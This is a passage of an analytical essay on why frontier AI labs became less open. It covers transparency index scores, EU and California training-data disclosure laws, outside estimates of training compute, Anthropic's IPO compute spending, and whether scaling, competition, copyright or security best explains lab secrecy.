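The two cases make it riskier for a lab to name a source than to disclose its type. A lab that reports training on "books" doesn't reveal whether it bought them, but if it names a pirate library, it admits to the kind of conduct that Alsup found unlawful. A lab that bought or licensed all its data has less to fear from plaintiffs, although it may still want to hide its data mixture from competitors.

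Secrecy protects the labs only partly. Anthropic had not published a list of the books it used, but the lawsuit revealed its library. Withholding such a list still makes it harder for authors to find out whether they have a claim.

### How the Transparency Index awards its points

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main attempt to measure what AI companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects.

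Each indicator is worth one point, with no partial credit. A company gets one point for disclosing the compute used in its final training run and another for naming its compute provider. All 13 companies got a point for publishing a change log. The compute figure, which is closely guarded, therefore counts no more toward the total than a change log, which is a routine document.

Two researchers scored each company on each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled the rest by discussion, then sent the results to the companies, which could correct them or disclose more. Scores rose by almost 10 points on average during this stage, so the Index partly measures how much effort a company puts into answering.

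The Index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, or 40 as Stanford University (2025) reports it. Much of the fall comes from a change in the companies scored, as five left the Index after 2024 and four joined. The averages below come from the individual scores in both editions.

| Companies | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year | 58 | 41 |
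| Nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 |
| Seven of the nine whose scores fell | 54 | 39 |
| The other two, IBM and Writer | 60 | 84 |
| Five scored only in 2024 | 63 | Not scored |
| Four scored only in 2025 | Not scored | 22 |

The average for the same nine companies fell by 6 points, about a third of the headline drop of 17. Even these scores aren't directly comparable, because the researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged. They added 55 and changed, split or merged the rest, often making them stricter.

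All nine companies submitted reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025, so the researchers searched public documents for those two instead. Mistral's score fell the most, by 37 points, but the model scored had also changed, from one with open weights to one without.

Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations to train its model, but gave no such figure in 2025. The number of companies that described the stages of training also fell. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) therefore supports the claim that several important companies disclosed less, but not the claim that transparency across the industry fell by 17 points. Stanford CRFM's page for the Index still presents the December 2025 edition as the latest.

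The results for data and compute are more useful than the totals. This table gives the share of available points that each selected company received. "Data sources" covers how a company acquired its data, and "data properties" includes the amount of data, its languages and whether outsiders can inspect it.

| Company | Data sources | Data properties | Compute | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
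| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95 |
| Writer | 58% | 40% | 100% | 72 |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% | 46 |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 11% | 41 |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 0% | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | 44% | 32 |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 22% | 31 |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 11% | 14 |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 26% | 41 |

Google and xAI each scored 11% for compute, a single point earned by disclosing that they use their own computers. Anthropic and OpenAI got most of their points for policies, safeguards and other information about how people use their models. Although DeepSeek and Meta released their weights, they received only one of the five points for data properties.

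No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model, and only IBM named its sources of licensed data. IBM put the cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pretraining run. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, put its costs at $7 million to $8 million. Both companies showed that a commercial developer can disclose such information, but neither was revealing how to build a frontier model. Wan and colleagues found that the companies whose models are thought to have used the most compute were the least open about it.

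They suggest that copyright suits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies may hide their compute because they see it as a competitive advantage. But business customers may demand information about data, because they take on some of the risk when they build on a model. This could explain why the three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, although Amazon does too and scored only 39.

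### Disclosure duties in Europe and California

Both the European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, whether or not they release the weights.

| | EU AI Act | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones | January 2026, for systems released since 2022 |
| Sources | Large public datasets by name, and the web domains that supplied the most text | The sources or owners of the datasets |
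| Amount of data | Broad ranges | General ranges |
| Other contents | Use of licensed, user and synthetic data, and how the developer handled opt-outs | Whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them |
| Exemptions | Smaller companies may list fewer domains | Some security, aircraft and national defence systems |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the law itself |

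Under the EU's template, developers list the top 10% of domains by the amount of text collected. This would show whether a developer relied heavily on a particular newspaper or forum, but a small website could supply text without appearing on the list. Developers report the size of their training data in very wide ranges, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a developer could comply without letting anyone estimate its training compute.

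EU regulators can learn more than the public. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission of such a model but does not have to publish the exact amount of compute. The Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026. The 2025 Index came too early to measure the Act's effect, but Wan and colleagues expect the summaries the Act requires to make training data less opaque.

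California's summaries are also of limited use to individual authors and artists. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on one of her drawings. A summary might name a dataset and the period when xAI collected it, which gives her somewhere to look. But AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works, so she may never learn whether her drawing was used.

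The law also lacks its own means of enforcement. The state would probably have to sue under its general law against unfair competition.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025 to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes its three arguments. The company claims that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that it destroys the value of trade secrets, and that its wording is too vague. A judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed. The appeals court heard the arguments on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later.

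The free-speech argument has the widest implications. xAI wants the appeals court to apply the strictest test, which few laws survive. The lower court used an intermediate test and accepted that the state had a valid interest in the information. California prefers the most lenient test and argues that consumers need accurate information to choose between products. If the appeals court adopts the strictest test, companies could use the ruling to challenge other disclosure laws, including those on safety.

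xAI argued in the lower court that consumers don't care about training data. In reply, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, point to a widely used collection of images in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. The researchers could find it only because they could examine the collection. Rashkovich works for an organisation that filed a brief against xAI, but the example is a good one. It supports giving researchers access to the data, however, which is much more than AB 2013 requires. The general summary that California asks for would probably not have revealed those images.

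### Estimating compute from outside

Neither law makes developers publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI does this in two main ways. If it knows the number of parameters and training tokens, it can use the 6ND formula. Otherwise it can multiply the number of chips by the length of the training run, the chips' maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieved in practice.

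The first Llama paper gives enough information to calculate what share of the chips' maximum speed was achieved in training. Its largest model had 65 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 5.5 × 10^23 operations. Meta reported about 1.02 million A100 chip-hours. At their maximum speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, the chips could have done 1.15 × 10^24 operations in that time, so they achieved about 48% of their maximum.

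For GPT-4, the leaked figures include a share of 32% to 36%. Using 25,000 A100 chips, 95 days and a share of 34% gives

25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 operations,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Epoch AI's own estimate is 2.1 × 10^25. The same leak put GPT-4 at about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, from which the 6ND formula also gives 2.2 × 10^25. The agreement suggests that the leaked numbers are consistent with each other, but it can't confirm them, because they all come from one source.

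Companies sometimes disclose enough for a rough estimate of training compute without giving the total. Microsoft used 16,000 GB200 chips for 38 days. Assuming each chip ran at 40% of its maximum speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, together they did about 5 × 10^25 operations. The estimate would be higher if Microsoft used less precise arithmetic, which these chips perform faster.

For the leading closed models of 2026, outsiders generally don't know the parameter and token counts, or how many chips were used and for how many days. To estimate the compute used for reinforcement learning, they would also need to know how many attempts the model made and how long those attempts were. A lab may also have used a larger, unreleased model to write training text, and it is unclear whether that compute should count towards the smaller model.

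### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic received no points for compute in the 2025 Index, but it had to describe its finances when it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 26 October 2026, it filed a 335-page prospectus (an S-1) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, published by Tom's Hardware, used the prospectus to estimate how the company divides its spending on compute and infrastructure.

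| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free use of Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The first two rows are Anthropic's figures, and the last two are estimates by Tom's Hardware. The total for 2026 is about $1.5 billion a month, as much as the whole *Bartz* settlement. At least two-thirds of that went to training, research and internal use, up from about half the year before. Anthropic's compute spending was therefore growing mainly because of its own research and development.

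These figures allow only a very rough estimate of computing power. If Anthropic paid $2 an hour for the equivalent of an H100 chip and ran it at 40% of its maximum speed, $5.93 billion would buy about 4 × 10^27 operations. That total would have to cover all experiments, failed runs and internal use of Claude over six months, as well as training several models. The price is also a guess, since Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and does not disclose how much of each it uses.

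Anthropic treats its compute as a single shared resource and does not disclose how it decides what share goes to training, research and customers. Anthropic's IPO filing also blacks out the total of its future computing commitments, International Business Times UK reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. MarketWatch added up individual agreements and put the potential spending at up to $807 billion, but the agreements have different terms and Anthropic may not have to pay for all of them. An earlier confidential version of the prospectus gave a figure of at least $518 billion over about a decade.

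Securities law thus revealed how much a frontier lab spends on compute, which no AI law had done. Investors need to know whether Anthropic can pay its bills, but not how many operations went into each model, so the filing is much less useful for testing a scaling law.

### Complete disclosure on a smaller scale

Some developers release their training data along with their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the weights, training text and code of its OLMo models, as well as copies saved during training. Bordt and colleagues used these copies in their OLMo-7B experiment with leaked test questions. The institute also offers a tool that searches the training text for passages matching a model's answer, which is closer to what the illustrator would need than a summary.

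The largest model in the OLMo 3 family, released in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on nearly 6 trillion tokens, using about 10^24 operations. Apertus, which Swiss universities and their national supercomputing centre released two months earlier, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, using about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Its developers published the weights, the code and the means to rebuild the training data. They excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even when the text came from older crawls.

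Apertus used about ten times the compute of Chinchilla, the model that showed labs how to divide compute between model size and data, so full disclosure is possible well beyond Chinchilla's scale. But Meta used six times as much compute as Apertus for its largest Llama 3 model, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is more than three times the Apertus figure. The developers of OLMo and Apertus don't depend on selling access to their models, so they lose little when a rival copies their methods. They still have to consider copyright, because anyone can search their training text for a protected work.

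## Whether belief in scaling explains the loss of openness

Frontier labs became more closed during the years in which they scaled up, but that alone doesn't show that scaling was the cause. The argument that it was has five steps:

1. Scaling makes better models predictable but expensive.
2. A lab needs investors to pay for them.
3. Investors want returns, so the lab must sell something that rivals cannot cheaply copy.
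4. A published recipe saves rivals the cost of finding it themselves.
5. The lab therefore publishes less.

### From compute costs to closed weights

OpenAI's history supports the claim that labs seek investors because training is expensive. In Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023), Sutskever says it would have been better, in a sense, for OpenAI to stay a non-profit until it completed its mission. But large neural networks need very expensive data centres, and donations are harder to raise than investments because donors never get their money back.

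The need for revenue explains Google's behavior less well. Google could pay for its models out of advertising income, yet it still restricted publication in 2023. The timing at OpenAI also fits the argument poorly. Microsoft invested in July 2019, and over the next ten months OpenAI published its scaling laws and most of the recipe for GPT-3. It kept GPT-3's weights and sold access to the model, but it did not withhold a flagship model's whole recipe until GPT-4, in March 2023. The need for revenue can explain why OpenAI kept the weights closed in 2020, but not why it went on publishing its methods after taking Microsoft's money.

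Chinese companies provide a second test of the link between cost and closed weights. Alibaba kept the weights of its largest models private from September 2025, and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, offered a closed model the following spring. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes this to the teams' need to make money. Gulf investors had put about $100 million into Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI.

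Releasing weights can be costly for a company that sells access to its models. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* reports on an Epoch AI study of Zhipu's release of GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026. Twelve other companies were selling access to the model within about a day, and 26 within three weeks. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, Zhipu's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. Total use of the model grew by 17%, but Zhipu's own daily volume fell by 70%. The study also estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

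However, a lab that needs revenue to cover high costs can raise it without closing its weights. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large resellers to make a commercial agreement with it. *Alibaba plans to charge big users of its next open-source AI model*, in The Indian Express, reports that Moonshot asks for up to 30% of their revenue and that Alibaba planned similar terms for its next large Qwen model. Forkast, a news site, lists a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion parameters among the open releases of August 2026. Alibaba thus went back to releasing very large models once it had a way to charge for them.

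### Why a recipe is worth hiding

If compute alone determined how good a model is, a lab would lose little by publishing its methods, because rivals with fewer chips could not use them to catch up and rivals with more chips would not need them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* seems to support that premise. In its data on 809 models, training compute explains 80% to 90% of the performance of the best ones.

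But a method can account for a small share of the difference between two models and still be very valuable. Suppose a leading lab has ten times a rival's compute and its methods are twice as efficient, so its effective compute is 20 times the rival's. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 77% of that gap and methods for 23%. Yet if the rival is about to spend $1 billion on training, learning the methods is worth as much to it as another $1 billion of compute.

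The training recipe matters most between labs of similar size. If two labs have the same number of chips, compute explains none of the difference between their models. OpenAI therefore had more to fear from Google learning its recipe than from a university learning it, and the average over 809 models is little evidence about the rivalry between OpenAI and Google.

The study is also a poor guide to how good any one lab's secrets are. It estimates that DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft 60.5 times. Microsoft's large lead probably reflects the kinds of models it made, since the study finds weak evidence that developers of small models score better on this measure. Both figures also come from a single set of exam questions, for which some companies may have prepared more than others.

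The most valuable secrets are those that take a lot of compute to discover, such as a good mixture of training data. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study which reinforcement learning methods keep working at scale. Knowing which ideas fail in large runs is valuable too, because it saves a rival from testing them.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI labs spend most of their compute on experiments. A rival that learned a lab's training recipe could therefore save more than the cost of the final training run suggests. Some of these recipes are very short. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets* quotes Amodei as saying "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was asking the US government for help against spies, so he had a reason to stress the secrets' value, but a small change in a training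 program can plausibly take a lot of compute to find.

The fourth step of the argument holds, but it fits poorly with the strongest form of the scaling hypothesis, which is that only compute matters. A lab that believed this would have little reason to hide its methods. The labs' secrecy suggests they believed that both scale and methods mattered.

### How quickly secrets spread

Keeping an idea secret is worthwhile only if it delays rivals. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that some advances give a lab an advantage for only weeks, while others might do so for years. How long the advantage lasts depends largely on what outsiders can see. They can easily notice that a model reasons before it answers, but a trick used in training may leave no visible trace. Even the most valuable ideas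 can be easy to steal, since someone could give away the central idea of the transformer in a casual conversation.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading labs as a "single, tightly connected ecosystem" because top researchers often move between them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that confidentiality agreements may protect specific information but don't stop people from using their general skill and experience elsewhere. For example, researchers can remember which approaches failed even if they aren't allowed to copy a training program.

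Two cases give some idea of how quickly rival labs learn or rediscover unpublished results. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck and Anders on Redwood Research's blog, says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. It doesn't say whether these people discovered the laws independently or heard about them. OpenAI's work on reasoning models stayed secret for longer. It existed by November 2023, and OpenAI released o1 ten months later. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after that.

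DeepSeek could move quickly partly because o1 had shown that the approach worked. Epoch AI's newsletter compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed after the first had shown it was possible. It also says that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. These examples probably make copying look faster than it usually is, because they are successful imitations of famous systems and nobody outside a lab can count the secrets that have not spread.

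Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without learning how it was made, by training on its answers. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to transfer much of its reasoning ability to another model. Epoch AI cites an estimate that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on a mathematics exam where R1 scored 79.8%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI's author guesses that training on outputs can make up for having several times less compute, but not ten times less.

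Withholding papers does not stop this kind of copying. A lab would have to restrict access to the model or detect customers who collect too many answers. Secrecy about methods therefore seems to give a lab a lead of months more often than years. Buck and Anders equate a lab's inside information to about 2.5 months of advance knowledge, though this is a personal guess about information relevant to safety, and a competitor might value commercial secrets more highly. A few months can still matter a lot to a company competing for customers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that if companies keep more of their improvements to themselves, developers with little compute will catch up more slowly.

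### Competition after ChatGPT

Competition explains the timing of the loss of openness better than belief in scaling does. When Branwen wrote *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* in May 2022, DeepMind and Google Brain were scaling up but still publishing papers about their largest models. He expected the biggest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use those models directly. He later called this his most important wrong prediction, because ChatGPT's success that November caused a "Sputnik moment" and the companies rushed to compete. Within three months, Google introduced a new publication rule, which Dean reportedly linked to OpenAI's use of Google's papers. Google had believed in scaling for at least a year by then, so that belief can't explain the rule's timing.

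Sutskever also gave competition as the main reason for OpenAI's reduced openness in 2023. The day after GPT-4's release, he told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", as Vincent reports in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to build and that many companies wanted to do the same. At Stanford a month later, he said that the decision to keep models closed was then in "the competitive phase" and that safety would become the main reason as models grew more capable. These statements are fairly good evidence, because safety would have been the more flattering reason to give.

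Competition and scaling overlap as causes. ChatGPT was a product of scaling, and the predictable gains from scale made it easier for other companies to justify large investments. But competition can also make a lab more open. When asked after DeepSeek's success with R1 whether OpenAI would consider publishing more of its research, Altman said he was in favour, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025).

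### Safety, copyright and national security

Fear of misuse better explains why a lab sometimes holds back a model it could sell. A company that has spent heavily on training and owes its investors a return should want to release its best model. OpenAI nevertheless held back GPT-6.1 Astra to do more safety work, and it delayed the full GPT-2 in 2019, before it had any outside investors. Safety concerns explain withheld methods less well, since they give little reason to hide the type of chip used to train GPT-4.

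Sutskever predicted in 2023 that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI is unwise. By late 2026, safety had become a more prominent reason for restricting access, as he expected, but there was still no consensus. Mistral and several Chinese companies were still releasing the weights of large models, and OpenAI itself had released gpt-oss. Meta had closed its main model in April but released a version of it in October, while keeping its strongest models closed.

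Copyright explains why companies that give away their weights still hide their training data. If they were protecting their spending on scale, they would have more reason to hide the weights, which that spending produced, than a list of books. When Vincent asked whether legal liability was one reason for OpenAI's silence, Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not answer when asked whether OpenAI could rule out having used pirated material. His silence is weak evidence, since lawyers might advise it whether or not the company had used such material. But copyright gives a lab no reason to hide its parameter count or learning rate.

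National security best explains why direct competitors cooperate to keep their technology from foreign companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shared information about how to stop others, especially in China, from copying their models. The *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness* argues that the methods for building AGI will deserve the same protection as the blueprints of a B-21 bomber. The RAND report describes what strong protection would involve, including isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, but takes no position on which methods labs should protect. The three companies may also have a commercial reason to cooperate, since Chinese models put pressure on their prices.

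Government policy can encourage openness as well as secrecy. Thorbecke reports in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI* that China's government has endorsed open source. US export controls may have made open weights more attractive to Chinese labs by limiting their supply of chips. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that releasing weights lets a company like Moonshot spread its influence even when it lacks the hardware to serve every user.

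### Labs that scaled and stayed open

If scaling were enough to make a lab secretive, several labs should have closed much earlier than they did.

| Developer and period | What it shared | Other income | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2022 | Chinchilla's methods, but not its weights | Google's advertising | Near the front, without a chatbot to sell |
| Meta, 2023 to 2024 | Weights and many methods | Advertising | Behind OpenAI |
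| Alibaba, 2023 to mid-2025 | Weights | Cloud computing and online shopping | Behind American labs |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot, 2024 to 2026 | Weights and many methods | Little known | Behind American labs, with fewer chips |

None of these developers stood to lose much from sharing at the time. DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had other income. Alibaba could profit from its open models, because developers who used them often also rented its computers. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads by January 2026, and that its revenue from AI-related cloud products had at least doubled year on year for nine consecutive quarters. Alibaba still closed its best models when it wanted to earn more from them directly.

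The openness of DeepSeek and Moonshot is harder to explain, because both sell access to their models and lose some sales to other companies that host them. Both were behind the leading labs, though, so they had less to reveal to a leader about their methods than a leader had to reveal to them. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on key benchmarks, so being behind may not explain Moonshot's openness for much longer.

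Income from other sources does not guarantee that a lab will stay open. Google had such income but became less open in 2023, when its research seemed to be helping a competitor threaten its main business. Other income and a position behind the leader both encourage openness because they reduce what a lab expects to lose by sharing.

### How much scaling explains

Scaling alone does not explain the loss of openness, since DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese labs scaled heavily while sharing a great deal. Secrecy doesn't require scaling either. Sutskever's current company bets more on new ideas than on compute and won't describe those ideas. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that companies might guard their innovations more closely if ideas came to matter more than compute. Software companies were also secretive long before they trained large models. *Private Accountability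 in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that patents and copyright protect algorithms poorly, so companies rely on trade secrets, which lose their legal protection once they become public.

OpenAI probably would not have become closed in the way it did without scaling. If it had not needed so much compute, it might have remained a donor-funded laboratory with little to sell. At the other labs, scaling was one pressure among several. It made good methods more valuable, because they saved more compute, and it raised the revenue a lab needed. Competition seems to have determined when Google and OpenAI stopped publishing their most valuable methods. This conclusion rests mainly on these two companies, which changed course within weeks of each other, so other events of early 2023 may also have mattered.

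Two future developments could make these causes easier to tell apart. If the cost of training a frontier model fell sharply but competition stayed intense, the scaling explanation predicts that labs would publish more, and the competition explanation predicts that they would not. A clear lead for Moonshot or DeepSeek would also help. If the new leader kept publishing its methods while selling access to its models, being behind would matter less to openness than the record so far suggests. If it stopped publishing without a large increase in its costs, that would be strong evidence that labs close mainly to protect a lead.
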